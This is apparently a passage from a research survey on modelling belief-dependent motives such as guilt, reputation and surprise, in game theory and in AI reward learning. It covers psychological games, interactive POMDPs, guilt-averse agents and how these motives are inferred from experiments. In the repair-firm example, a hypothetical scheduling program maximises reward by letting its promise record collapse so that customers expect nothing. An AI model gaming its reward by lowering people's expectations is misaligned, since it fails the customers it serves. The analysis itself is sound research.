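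The substitution fails when B changes. In the die-rolling model with θ = 3, if the audience sees only the claim, a claim of 5 francs is worth 0 whether or not it is true. If the audience also sees the roll, a true claim of 5 is worth 5, and a claim of 5 after rolling a zero is worth 5 − 3 × 5 = −10. A reward fitted to rolls and claims in the original setting would give 0 in both cases. The designer could add "the audience can see the roll" to the history, but the original data contain no cases where the audience could see it.

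A reward on beliefs transfers better when the observer's view changes. Lepers and colleagues extend the model to observers who see only part of what happens. In their version, giving the observer a better view changes how her belief develops but not the reward for each belief, so the designer only has to update the model of the observer.

The model of the observer is the weak point. Lepers and colleagues assume that the robot knows everything the observer sees, and B is only the belief that the robot attributes to her. B also depends on how she expects the robot to behave, which may differ from how it does behave. A robot that takes a detour to make its destination obvious isn't behaving as she expected it to for any destination. If she notices, she will start interpreting its movements differently, and B will no longer be fixed.

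### Beliefs about facts and beliefs about actions

Bayesian games are a standard tool in economics for modelling situations in which people are unsure of the facts or of what others know. Each player has a "type", which summarises what that player knows and believes. *Bayesian Games with Intentions* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2020) gives three conditions under which such a game can capture a preference about beliefs: the possible states of the world must specify the information that the beliefs are about, types must encode beliefs about those states, and utility must depend on types.

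In their example, a teacher asks a student a yes-or-no question. The student has no idea, and he minds being wrong more if a classmate knows the answer.

| What the student does | Classmate doesn't know the answer | Classmate knows the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 5 | 5 |
| Answers wrongly | −5 | −15 |
| Guesses (average) | **0** | −5 |
| Passes | −2 | **−2** |

He should guess if she doesn't know and pass if she does. This preference meets all three conditions, because the right answer is a fact about the world, her type records what she believes about it, and his utility depends on her type. A designer could handle it by adding her knowledge to the state, just as they could add the weather, because his decision to guess or pass doesn't affect whether she already knew.

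The states in a Bayesian game can't capture surprise, because surprise concerns a belief about what a player will do, and the states don't specify actions. Adding actions to the states would interfere with finding an equilibrium. To test an equilibrium, a theorist checks whether each type would do better with a different action, but if the state already fixes what that type does, there is no other action to consider.

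Bjorndahl and colleagues therefore give each player an intended action and an actual one. Other players hold beliefs about the intended action, and utility can depend on both actions and on these beliefs. For example, a player who likes to surprise her opponent gets a utility of 1 if the opponent put no probability on what she actually does, and 0 otherwise. In equilibrium, all players do what they intended, and none could get higher utility by acting differently while the intentions stayed fixed.

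The drawback is that an equilibrium may not exist. An ordinary Bayesian game with finitely many types and actions always has one, provided players can randomise. But consider a player who prefers left if her opponent thinks she might go right, and prefers right if he is certain she will go left. Suppose he knows her plan. She would then rather go left for certain if the plan includes any chance of going right, and rather go right if the plan is to go left for certain. No plan is stable, because her payoff jumps when he becomes certain. The woman sending flowers or chocolates could settle on a coin toss because her payoff changed gradually with the man's expectation.

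Games with intentions include the 1989 psychological games as a special case. They are themselves a special case of the 2009 framework.

### Giving the observer an imaginary move

Another way to avoid beliefs is to pretend that the observer reports them, a device Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe mainly for image concerns. The theorist adds a move in which the observer states her belief and is paid in a way that makes honesty optimal. For example, she might state the probability that someone is generous and receive 1 minus the square of her error. If she thinks the probability is 70 per cent, saying so earns her 0.79 on average, against 0.75 for saying 50 per cent and 0.70 for saying 100. Her report is now part of the outcome, so an ordinary utility function can depend on it. As long as the other player trusts her to report rationally, the new game and the old one lead to the same behaviour.

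Battigalli and Dufwenberg accept that such a translation can make known techniques available, but they say that concluding psychological game theory is therefore unnecessary confuses "formalism with reality". If the observer is passive in real life, a model in which she moves misdescribes the situation. No one has shown that the translation works for every interesting psychological game. The only article they know of on the subject, by Kolpin in 1992, covers just the 1989 class, and they find its assumptions too convoluted to be practical.

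Reward learning also faces a more practical difficulty, because an imaginary report leaves no record. A developer who wants τ in the data has to ask real drivers, and asking can change their answers. Suppose a driver knows that Tipper will see his forecast of her tip and that her θ is above 1. He could forecast that she will tip everything in her wallet. Paying him for accuracy wouldn't deter him, because she would tip the amount he forecast and so make the forecast correct.

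### When expectations depend on the policy

Even perfect measurements of people's expectations go out of date if those expectations depend on how the AI system behaves. Suppose a repair firm trains a program to schedule its visits. The firm promises each customer a visit on a particular day, worth $10 to the customer. Keeping the promise costs the firm $2 on four days out of five, and $9 on the fifth, when emergencies come in. The program's reward is minus that cost if it keeps the promise, and minus the amount by which the customer's payoff falls short of what she expected if it breaks the promise. This penalty is simple guilt with θ = 1.

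Customers base their expectations on the firm's record. If it has kept a fraction k of its promises, they expect service worth 10 × k dollars, so the program loses that amount when it breaks a promise. Keeping promises on emergency days is worthwhile only if k is above 0.9, and keeping them on ordinary days only if k is above 0.2.

| Record at the start | Penalty for a broken promise | Best policy | Where the record settles | Average reward there |
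|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5 | Keep every promise | 100% | −3.4 |
| 85% | 8.5 | Break promises on emergency days | 80% | −3.2 |
| 15% | 1.5 | Break every promise | 0% | 0 |

The formula and the costs are the same in every row. Keeping promises raises what customers expect, so breaking the next one carries a larger penalty and the program has more reason to keep it. Suppose a developer fits an outcome-based reward at a firm that keeps 80 per cent of its promises. The reward will score a missed visit at −8, which makes it better to miss visits on emergency days. At a firm with a perfect record, the correct score is −10, and the program should make the visit even on those days.

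If customers learn only from the record, the designer can add the record to the state, which makes their expectations a fixed function of history again. The program can then account for how its behavior changes what customers expect. But if it gives enough weight to future reward, it will let the record collapse, because its reward is highest when nobody expects anything.

Adding the record to the state isn't enough if customers can learn about the policy in other ways. They may hear from people whose repair firm uses the same program, or work out what its reward encourages. Their expectations can then change before this firm has kept or broken any promises. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the environment responds to actions according to fixed rules, but here each new version of the policy changes how customers respond.

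Game theorists handle this circularity by requiring beliefs to match behaviour. *Expectation vs. Reality* uses this requirement to replace each belief in the calculation with the probability of the action it concerns. But more than one pattern of behaviour may satisfy the requirement. In one of the paper's examples, from Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti, a proposal goes at random to one of two reviewers. One always rejects, and the other prefers to accept if she thinks the proposer believes the chance of acceptance is above one in six.

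If the second reviewer always accepts, the overall chance is one in two, so she should accept. If she never accepts, the chance is zero, so she should reject. If she accepts a third of the time, the chance is one in six and she is indifferent. All three are equilibria. The proposer feels worse about a rejection the more confident he was, and his utility is −1 when she always accepts but 0 when she never does. The paper's method generally looks for the equilibrium with the highest total utility, but here always accepting and never accepting tie.

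### Planning with models of other minds

An AI system can carry an explicit model of what another agent believes, instead of looking for beliefs that match behaviour. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) extends the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a planning problem in which the agent can't see the true state and acts on the probabilities of possible states. The extended version, the interactive POMDP, adds a model of the other agent to the state, including that agent's beliefs. The reward can depend on any part of this larger state, so it can express Tipper's guilt, although Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi say that "usually only the physical state will matter". An agent can change another's beliefs only by doing something that the other observes.

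The models are nested. A level-0 agent has beliefs about the physical world and treats other agents' actions as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 agents, a level-2 agent has beliefs about level-1 agents, and so on. Tipper has to be at level 2 or higher, because she thinks about a driver who is thinking about her tip. But a level-1 driver imagines a level-0 passenger, who has no beliefs about what drivers expect. The guilt term in that passenger's utility is therefore undefined, so the designer has to assume some tip for her.

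Nesting thus limits beliefs about beliefs to a chosen depth. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi see advantages in this over relying on equilibria, since there can be many equilibria, and an equilibrium doesn't specify what an agent should do when others depart from it. But their agents can fail to predict anyone who reasons more deeply than they do. Adding levels doesn't fully solve this, because a perfectly optimal agent would have to model the other agent's model of itself. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the resulting impossibility to Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

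Planning also takes a lot of computation. With M possible models at each level and l levels, the planner has to solve on the order of M^l POMDPs, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels. Solving even one POMDP with a finite number of steps is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. No algorithm can solve every POMDP with an infinite number of steps.

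Researchers have therefore looked for approximations. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) randomly samples the possible models. It notes that updates to another agent's nested beliefs don't seem to fit into an ordinary POMDP's transition function, which describes how states change. Lepers and colleagues can make their conversion because their observer is passive and their robot knows what the observer has seen.

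*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) reduces planning time to a polynomial by predicting the other agent's actions as if that agent could see everything. This shortcut may be reasonable for predicting moves, but it would work poorly for image concerns, which often depend on what the audience can't see.

More recent systems use neural networks. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) points out that inferring what another agent believes requires simulating its plans, and planning requires simulating how one's own actions will change that agent's beliefs. In the paper, trained networks approximate the inference, so the system doesn't have to repeat all of it at every step.

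In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) reward agents for predicting one another's beliefs. In their game, a team tries to get close to a target, one of two landmarks, without letting an adversary work out which one it is. No agent is told at the start which landmark is the target, but the team's members can observe a combined measure of their distances from it, while the adversary has to infer it from their movements. The team scored 2.21 when agents formed beliefs only about the game itself, and 2.76 when the team was also rewarded for predicting others' beliefs. The adversary's score fell from −15.2 to −17.8. These are averages over five training runs in one simple environment. Training also requires direct access to every agent's beliefs, which is possible when the agents are all programs but not when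 some are people. An agent that predicts beliefs accurately also need not prefer that others hold one belief rather than another.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, model a person's second-order belief, which is her estimate of what the robot believes she wants. The robot is uncertain about her preferences, and she uses this estimate to choose actions that correct the robot's beliefs. In two simulated tasks, modelling her estimate brought her beliefs and the robot's closer together and improved the robot's understanding of her preferences. The model treats the robot's beliefs only as a means to getting the task right and gives her no preference about what the robot thinks of her.

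### Artificial agents with guilt

In *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) added guilt to the reward of agents trained to play the Stag Hunt. Two players do best if they hunt the stag together, but a player who hunts it alone gets little or nothing. Hunting hares is the safe choice. In one version, the payoffs are:

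| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts stag** | 40 each | Agent 0, partner 30 |
| **Agent hunts hare** | Agent 30, partner 0 | 20 each |

Each agent keeps two probabilities: how likely its partner is to cooperate, and how likely it thinks its partner believes it is to cooperate. From these it calculates φ (phi), the payoff that it thinks its partner expects. It then learns from the reward

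own payoff − θ · max(φ − partner's payoff, 0)

which is simple guilt with an estimate in place of the partner's real expectation.

If both probabilities are 50 per cent, φ is the average of 40, 0, 30 and 20, or 22.5. When both players hunt hare, the partner gets 20, which is 2.5 less than φ. The agent's reward is then 20 − 2.5θ, compared with 0 for hunting the stag alone, which would give the partner 30. If θ is above 8, the agent prefers the stag even when its partner hunts hares, and mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises. But if both probabilities are 20 per cent, φ is only 19.2. Two hare-hunters still get 20 each, so neither disappoints the other, and an agent whose partner hunts hares will hunt them too, whatever the value of θ. Expectations have to rise first, as they do at the repair firm. Agents can raise them by cooperating, because each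 agent revises its estimate of its partner's belief based on its own latest action.

In the experiment with these payoffs, Nguyen and colleagues set θ to 200. Agents that updated their estimate of the partner's belief cooperated more than guilt-averse agents that didn't, especially when the initial chance of cooperation was low. In a version on a four-by-four grid, self-interested agents that started near the hares learned to catch them alone. Guilt-averse agents learned to hunt the stag, and did so faster than inequity-averse ones. When the agents started near the stag, guilt and inequity aversion worked about equally well.

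These agents act on beliefs, but in easy conditions. After each round, the experimenters told both players whether each had followed a cooperative policy. The agent used a formula to compute what its partner expected. The experiments had no human participants, and nobody measured what any partner expected.

Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, take the strength of guilt from human data instead of choosing it by hand. Their agents choose between a safe payment and a lottery, on behalf of themselves and a partner. An agent that gambles receives a penalty proportional to how far the partner's winnings fall below the lottery's average. Suppose the safe option pays 12 and the lottery is equally likely to pay 20 or 10. If the partner was sure the agent would choose the safe option and then gets 10 from the lottery, she is 2 short of what she expected. But the penalty is based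 on a shortfall of 5 from the lottery's average of 15, whatever she believed. An outcome-based reward could therefore represent this penalty, provided that the outcome includes the terms of the lottery.

The weight of this penalty, estimated from the happiness ratings of 40 people, was 1.118. Agents with that weight played safe 46 per cent of the time, close to the 48 per cent for humans, compared with 40 per cent for agents with a weight of 1 and 10 per cent for those with no penalty. But the standard error of the estimate is 7.39 (p = 0.44), so it isn't statistically distinguishable from 1, or even from zero. Each condition used a single random seed, which makes the difference between 46 and 40 per cent hard to interpret.

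*Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) models guilt without representing what anyone expects. Its simulated agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Guilt is a counter that rises by 1 whenever an agent defects. When the counter reaches the agent's threshold, the agent gives up some of its payoff to bring it down, and some agents then start cooperating. "Social" agents feel guilty only if the other player also feels guilty after defecting, and they give up extra payoff to find out. Guilt-prone strategies dominated over a wider range of payoff losses when agents interacted only with their neighbours in a network than when everyone could meet everyone. An agent that defects loses the same amount whether its partner expected cooperation or betrayal, so a reward defined on the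 players' moves and dispositions can represent this kind of guilt without including beliefs.

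## Can belief-dependent motives be recovered from observed behaviour?

Unlike the programmers who built guilt into artificial agents, someone observing a person has to infer motives from choices. In the trust game, the trustee's choices depend both on how prone to guilt he is and on how much he thinks the truster expects. Many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour.

### Guilt multiplied by expectation

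Suppose again that the trustee gets 10 if he shares and 14 if he grabs, while the truster gets 10 or nothing. Let q now be the trustee's estimate of how likely the truster thinks he is to share. He thinks she expects 10q, so grabbing is worth 14 − 10θq to him, and the advantage of sharing is

10 − (14 − 10θq) = 10θq − 4

Only the product of θ and q matters. Two trustees, Carl and Dan, both choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1.

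| Trustee | θ | q | θq | Advantage of sharing | How often he shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +2 | 88% |
| Dan | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | +2 | 88% |

Carl is twice as prone to guilt as Dan, but he thinks the truster is only half convinced that he will share, so θq is the same for both men. Watching more rounds won't tell them apart, and changing the payoffs won't either, as long as q stays the same. If grabbing pays 15 instead of 14, the advantage of sharing falls by 1 for both men, and if the truster's payoff from sharing doubles, the guilt term becomes 20θq for both.

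Carl and Dan stop behaving alike when the truster's expectations change. If she shows Carl that she is certain of him, his advantage rises to 8 and he practically always shares. If she shows Dan that she has doubts, his q drops to 0.5 and he shares only 27 per cent of the time. A learner that had mistaken one man for the other would get both predictions wrong.

The same 88 per cent could come from someone who feels no guilt. Ed feels none, but he values an equal split at 6 for its own sake, so his advantage is 6 − 4 = 2 whatever the truster expects.

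Assumptions about how people reason can narrow the range of possible θ. If the trustee takes the truster's trust as a sign that she thinks him at least 50 per cent likely to share, q is at least 0.5, and a θq of 0.6 puts θ between 0.6 and 1.2. But trustees often don't reason this way. In the 2025 trust-game experiment by Attanasi and colleagues, when trusters knew nothing about their partners, only 43 per cent of the trustees who expected to be trusted thought the truster put the chance of sharing at 50 per cent or more. *Measuring Belief-dependent Preferences without Data on Beliefs* instead derives bounds from an invariance property that guilt aversion and reciprocity have in common. With data from a Danish experiment, the bounds on the effect of reciprocity were tight.

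### Any reward can fit any behaviour

Carl and Dan are a mild case of a more general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns that reward function into behaviour and includes the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. They prove this by choosing a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.

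A trustee who always shares may dislike letting people down and act sensibly on that dislike. He may instead have no preference and share out of habit, or he may want to disappoint the truster but always choose the action that serves that aim worst. All three accounts fit everything he does, so observing him in more situations can't rule any of them out. If an assistant knows only his behaviour, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits that behaviour would make its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

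Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not help a learner reject the last two accounts, implausible as they seem, and makes matters worse. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The habit account needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself, so it is about as short as any account can be. Reversing the signs of a sensible planner and its reward adds almost nothing to the length, so the account in which the man longs to disappoint people is about as simple as the one in which he hates to. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest.

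Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which observation alone can't supply. People evidently share many of these, since they often agree about who is being irrational. The problem of θ and q is easier because it takes most of these assumptions for granted. If the learner assumes that trustees like money and usually choose what they prefer, the missing quantity is a belief, which researchers can ask about or change. But answers are also behaviour, and a learner that treats a trustee's stated belief as his actual belief is assuming that he knows what he believes and reports it honestly.

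### Data that tell the motives apart

The cleanest evidence comes from varying expectations at random. For example, an experimenter could find some trusters who are 50 per cent sure they can trust their partners and others who are certain, randomly assign them to trustees, and truthfully tell each trustee which kind of truster they have.

| Trustee | Shares if the truster is 50% sure | Shares if the truster is certain |
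|---|---|---|
| Carl (θ = 1.2) | 88% | almost 100% |
| Dan (θ = 0.6) | 27% | 88% |
| Ed (no guilt, values an equal split at 6) | 88% | 88% |

The response to the truster's expectation reveals θ, and whatever sharing remains when she expects nothing reveals other motives.

Asking trustees for their beliefs is easier, but false consensus can make a trustee's answer follow from his choice, which inflates estimates of how much guilt affects him. People may also choose what they find out. Rimbaud and Soldà (2024), in *Avoiding the cost of your conscience*, suggest that people torn between money and concern for others may be tempted to exploit uncertainty in the situation. This could bias estimates downward. If the trustees most prone to guilt arrange to hear that little is expected of them, they will keep the money without feeling guilty, and a learner who doesn't know what they have heard will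 conclude that guilt hardly affects them.

Having people make the same choice with and without an observer separates image concerns from simple guilt, which doesn't depend on whether the truster finds out. But the effect of an audience is roughly how much a person cares about its opinion multiplied by how far he thinks his choice will change that opinion. Someone who cares a lot (a weight of 4) but expects to shift the audience's estimate of him by only 0.2 behaves like someone who cares little (a weight of 1) and expects to shift it by 0.8. Removing the audience shows that the product is above zero, but to separate the two factors, the researcher must also find out what the person thinks the audience will conclude.

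Economists face a similar problem when studying people whose own beliefs affect their well-being, such as patients who avoid a medical test. *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences* proposes observing how people choose between menus, which are sets of options they can choose from later. In theory, these choices can identify people's preferences, their beliefs and how they update those beliefs, all at once. The dictators who paid a dollar to leave made such a choice, since they gave up the chance to divide the money. But the theory covers a person's own beliefs and would have to be extended to beliefs about what other people think.

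### The price of letting someone down

In the formula for simple guilt, θ is the amount of their own money that people would give up to avoid disappointing someone by one euro. Bellemare, Sebald and Strobel (2010), in *Measuring the Willingness to Pay to Avoid Guilt*, estimated θ using an internet panel representative of the Dutch population. A proposer could either end the game or let a responder choose between two divisions of money among four people, two of whom made no decisions. The researchers prepared 1,600 versions with different payoffs, which averaged between €20 and €25 per person, and paid out a random selection of the games.

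One group of 1,078 responders chose a division and then stated how many responders out of 100 they thought the proposer expected to choose each option. Another 540 saw the proposer's actual answer before choosing, so their own inclinations couldn't influence their beliefs about it.

| Source of the responder's belief | Estimated price of disappointing the proposer by €1 |
|---|---|
| Stated by the responder, taken at face value | €1.43 |
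| Stated by the responder, corrected for a link between guilt and beliefs | €0.39 |
| Shown to the responder, estimated without the correction | €0.56 |
| Shown to the responder, estimated with the correction | €0.79 |
| Assumed to match how responders actually chose | €0.66 |

Taken at face value, stated beliefs imply that people would give up €1.43 to spare a stranger a disappointment of €1. A correction accounts for the possibility that people who are unusually prone to guilt also state unusually demanding expectations. The data show such a link, and allowing for it cuts the estimate by almost three-quarters, to €0.39, which is only weakly distinguishable from zero (p = 0.064). The correction also changes the estimate for the responders who saw real beliefs, because the model fits both groups together. Bellemare and colleagues put the amount between €0.40 and €0.80, a range that reflects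 how much the answer depends on the method.

The method in the last row of the table uses no data on beliefs. It assumes that responders know how often people in their position choose each option and think that proposers know it too. In Carl and Dan's game, this assumption sets q to the observed 88 per cent, which gives θ = 0.6/0.88, or about 0.68. That would be wrong about both men. In the Dutch data, too, the beliefs people stated were often far from what others did or believed, and Bellemare and colleagues say that the data appear to reject the assumption. They still consider the method a good first approximation because its estimate falls within the range of the other estimates.

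In every row, concern for the proposer's income could also be mistaken for guilt. In this model, the proposer's disappointment equals the extra money the kinder option would have given her, multiplied by the probability she assigned to the responder choosing it. If that option would have given her €10 more and she thought it 60 per cent likely, her disappointment is €6. Suppose the responder feels no guilt but values each euro of her income at 40 cents. Choosing the harsher option then lowers his utility by the equivalent of €4, whatever she expected. The utility function that Bellemare and colleagues use includes the responder's own payoff and guilt but no separate value for the proposer's income. Estimates based on it would therefore attribute his concern to guilt, with a θ of 4/6, or about 0.67.

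This might help explain why they found a clear effect when they showed people real beliefs, while Ellingsen and colleagues, who looked at whether gifts rose with expectations, found none. However, a general concern for other people's income should also have produced apparent guilt towards the two players who never moved, but the estimate for them was small and insignificant. Responders may have cared specifically about the proposer, who had given them the choice.

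### A kind of "guilt" that needs no belief

*Inferring Hidden Motives* warns that, in general, if a utility function omits a motive, that motive's effect is attributed to the motives it does include. The word "guilt" can easily mislead here, because in the paper's own Utility Bayesian Model it means a dislike of having more than the other person, as in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, and doesn't depend on anyone's expectations. The experimenters knew every number that this kind of guilt depends on, so they could study it by varying payoffs alone. They drew each payoff at random from 1 to 5, which allows 625 different choices between two divisions.

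Simple guilt and a dislike of being ahead can be impossible to tell apart when every recipient expects half. Suppose a dictator divides $10 with such a recipient and gives x, which is less than 5. With θ = 1.2, simple guilt lowers his utility by 1.2 × (5 − x). He is ahead by 10 − 2x, so a dislike of being ahead with a weight of 0.6 lowers his utility by 0.6 × (10 − 2x), which is the same amount. His motive could be identified only if he faced a recipient who expected something other than half.

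### Asking about every possible expectation

Attanasi, Battigalli and their co-authors dealt with the missing belief by asking each trustee about eleven possible beliefs. In their trust game, both players get €1 if the truster stays out. If she trusts, the trustee either shares, so that each gets €2, or takes all €4.

In the questionnaire, the trustee imagines that he has taken the €4 and can now pay some of it back. He states how much he would return if the truster had thought he was 0 per cent likely to share, 10 per cent likely, and so on up to 100 per cent. Researchers don't need to measure his actual belief about what she thought, because each question specifies one.

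Attanasi and colleagues fit two numbers to each set of answers, G for guilt and R for reciprocity. The trustee's utility is

ln(1 + own payoff) − (G/4) × (her disappointment)² + R × (her kindness) × (her payoff)

If she thought he would share with probability p, she expected 2p euros, and her kindness works out as 1.5 − p. The disappointment is squared so that a partial repayment can be the best choice. With simple guilt as defined earlier, each euro returned would be worth the same until she got what she expected. The formula gives these repayments for three imaginary trustees:

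| Truster's belief that he would share | G = 2, R = 0 | G = 0.5, R = 0 | G = 0, R = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | €0 | €0 | €3.33 |
| 50% | €0.76 | €0.17 | €2.50 |
| 100% | €1.70 | €1.00 | €0 |

A trustee who repays more when the truster expects more shows signs of guilt, and a steeper rise indicates stronger guilt. Repayments that fall as the truster's expectation rises indicate reciprocity, because trusting someone is kinder when you doubt they will repay you. Both motives together can produce a U-shaped pattern, while a selfish trustee returns nothing whatever the truster expects.

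Of 160 trustees, 138 gave answers with one of the shapes the model allows. After fitting G and R to everyone, Attanasi and colleagues classify 55 per cent as mainly guilt-averse, 16 per cent as mainly reciprocal and 15 per cent as selfish. Another 5 per cent had U-shaped repayments. The remaining 9 per cent returned roughly the same sum whatever the truster had expected, much as Ed would.

The answers were hypothetical and unpaid, so a trustee could present himself as considerate without giving up any money. Seeing a column of eleven expectations may also make people think their answers should vary. Attanasi and colleagues found no significant difference between trustees who knew a truster would see their answers and trustees who knew nobody would, which is some evidence against deliberate posing.

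The trustees' later choices, made for real money, are better evidence. In 80 pairs, the truster saw her partner's questionnaire before they played. The fitted types gave a clear prediction for 58 of these pairs, and 35 of them (60 per cent) behaved as predicted. Guessing at random among the four possible combinations of choices would be right 25 per cent of the time. That is a weak baseline, because always predicting that the truster would stay out and the trustee would choose to take the money would have been right for 47 per cent of these pairs.

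The choices of trustees whose questionnaires stayed private reflect the product of guilt and expectation. Trustees who the model predicted would share whatever else they believed, as long as they thought the truster wanted money, shared only 44 per cent of the time. Those who also expected to be trusted, and thought the truster was at least 50 per cent sure they would share, did so 88 per cent of the time. Many of the others seem to have been capable of guilt but thought that little was expected of them. False consensus could account for part of the gap, since trustees reported their own beliefs rather than being assigned them. But trustees with higher fitted values of G and R didn't report systematically higher expectations, which is evidence against the simplest version of that explanation.

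### Separating goals from mistaken beliefs about the world

Machine learning researchers have made more progress with beliefs that affect only how a person pursues what she wants. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes an algorithm that infers preferences, false beliefs and lapses of self-control together. The algorithm defines a large set of possible agents, calculates how likely each would be to act as the observed person did, and uses Bayes' rule to compare them.

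In one example, a walker in a small simulated town takes the long way to a vegetarian café. The short way passes a doughnut shop, so she may be avoiding temptation. But the long way passes a noodle shop that happens to be closed, so perhaps she wanted noodles and didn't know. The value of setting out for the noodle shop is roughly how much she likes noodles multiplied by how likely she thinks it is to be open. This has the same form as θ times q. If she was sure the shop was closed, her walk reveals nothing about her taste for noodles, just as the behaviour of a trustee who thinks nothing is expected of him reveals nothing about his guilt. The algorithm returns the whole range of preferences and beliefs that fit her walk, rather than a single combination.

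The algorithm's inferences can also differ from a simple count of choices. A second walker ends up eating doughnuts on two trips out of three. The algorithm allows for people who discount delayed rewards so steeply that they choose a nearby doughnut over a café they prefer on reflection, and it assigns a 59 per cent probability to this walker preferring the café. A model that doesn't allow for such lapses infers that the walker prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues showed similar routes to human volunteers, who also explained them by temptation and false beliefs.

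Beliefs about shops are easier to infer than beliefs about what another person expects, because people often visibly change course when they discover they were wrong about a shop. When a walker reaches a locked shop door and turns round, an observer learns both what she wanted and what she had believed. A trustee who misjudges what the truster expects usually never finds out, so his later behaviour doesn't reveal the mistake.

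Inverse reinforcement learning has since been applied to people who must infer one another's goals. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) simulates a rescue task in which two agents with different skills search for victims and evacuate them. Earlier methods often assumed that teammates know one another's rewards. Wu and colleagues instead start from a list of possible reward profiles, such as wanting mainly to search or mainly to treat the injured. From a record of the team's actions, their method estimates the probability each agent would have given to each of its teammate's possible profiles at every step. It then finds the reward weights that best explain an agent's actions, given those changing beliefs.

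The method recovered the agents' actual rewards, both for teammates who knew each other's goals and for strangers. Its success depended heavily on the initial list of profiles. Profiles close to the truth led to accurate rewards, but including profiles with goals opposite to a teammate's kept the algorithm from converging.

These rewards depend on task outcomes and the agents' actions, not on what anyone thinks. An agent's beliefs about its teammate help it to coordinate, but its reward includes no penalty for letting the teammate down. A designer could add a guilt term, since the method already tracks beliefs. The method would then need to track what the teammate expects of the agent, as well as what the agent thinks the teammate wants. It would separate the guilt parameter θ from the expectations q by calculating q, assuming that everyone starts with the same known beliefs and updates them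 by Bayes' rule. A simulation can be built to satisfy that assumption, but with people, any error in the calculated expectations would cause an error in the estimated guilt.

### Inferring a concern for reputation from one choice

The most complete model of this kind, from *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023), includes a preference about what other people believe. The paper studies a game from the British television show *Golden Balls*. Two players secretly choose to split a pot of money or steal it. If both split, each gets half, and if both steal, neither gets anything. If only one steals, that player takes the whole pot. Stealing never earns a player less than splitting, yet contestants split about half the time, in front of a studio audience and viewers at home.

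The researchers began with an anonymous version of the game, in which a player has three motives: money, a dislike of getting more than the opponent and a dislike of getting less. The player also has a belief about whether the opponent will split, and chooses by a noisy rule like the Bradley–Terry formula.

The public version of the model adds three motives about what the audience will infer. The player wants to avoid seeming greedy, and to seem unwilling either to take advantage or to be taken advantage of. To work out what a choice would convey, the simulated player imagines an observer inferring the three private motives from it. Suppose observers think a fair-minded player splits 80 per cent of the time and a greedy one 20 per cent, and initially consider the player equally likely to be either. If he splits, they will be 80 per cent sure that he is fair-minded, and if he steals, only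 20 per cent sure. The model weights each of the audience's conclusions by how much the player cares about it, and increases these weights when the pot is larger.

An outcome-based reward leaves out this kind of belief-dependent preference, but Houlihan and colleagues show that a program can recover it from behaviour. Given a single choice, the program uses Bayes' rule to infer all six motives and the player's belief about the opponent. This approach, called inverse planning, resembles inverse reinforcement learning but starts from an explicit model of how the person thinks.

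Online volunteers who saw the same choice drew very similar conclusions. They thought a player who split cared less about money than one who stole, and more about people seeing that he valued other things above money. They thought a player who stole cared more about not looking like an easy target.

Houlihan and colleagues then tested the inferred motives by using them to predict emotions. Once the opponent's choice is revealed, the program compares what the player got with what he wanted, what he expected and what would have happened if either of them had chosen differently. It learned how these comparisons relate to 20 emotions, such as guilt, envy and pride, from the judgements of 554 volunteers. For the test, another 1,512 volunteers predicted the feelings of 20 particular players after seeing a photograph and a short description, such as "City council member, about to start campaigning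 for State Senate".

The scores below measure agreement with the volunteers. A score of 1 is perfect, and predictions with the right pattern but the wrong level score below 1. The last column covers only how each player's predicted feelings differed from a typical player's.

| Version of the model | All emotion predictions | Differences between players |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.854 | 0.439 |
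| Doesn't learn motives from the player's choice | 0.762 | 0.089 |
| Includes money but no social motives | 0.663 | 0.116 |

Volunteers expected someone who split and took home half the pot to be about as happy as someone who stole and took home all of it. The version of the model that considers only money can't reproduce that. But it leaves out the dislike of inequality as well as reputation, so the drop from 0.854 to 0.663 doesn't show how much reputation contributes by itself.

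One choice isn't enough to determine six motives and a belief. A player who splits may be fair, or may be selfish and anxious to look fair. The program can reach an answer because it starts from assumptions about how common each motive is, which the researchers fitted to volunteers' judgements. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, these are normative assumptions taken from people. People are a sensible source for them, but relying on their judgements means the program will tend to make the same mistakes they do.

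The test also didn't involve any real motives, because the researchers invented the players and their choices. They say they are modelling how observers explain behaviour, not whether the explanations are correct. The agreement of 0.854 is between the model's guesses and people's guesses about these fictional players. The model also can't distinguish a wish to be well thought of for its own sake from a wish to impress future partners, because it treats them in the same way.

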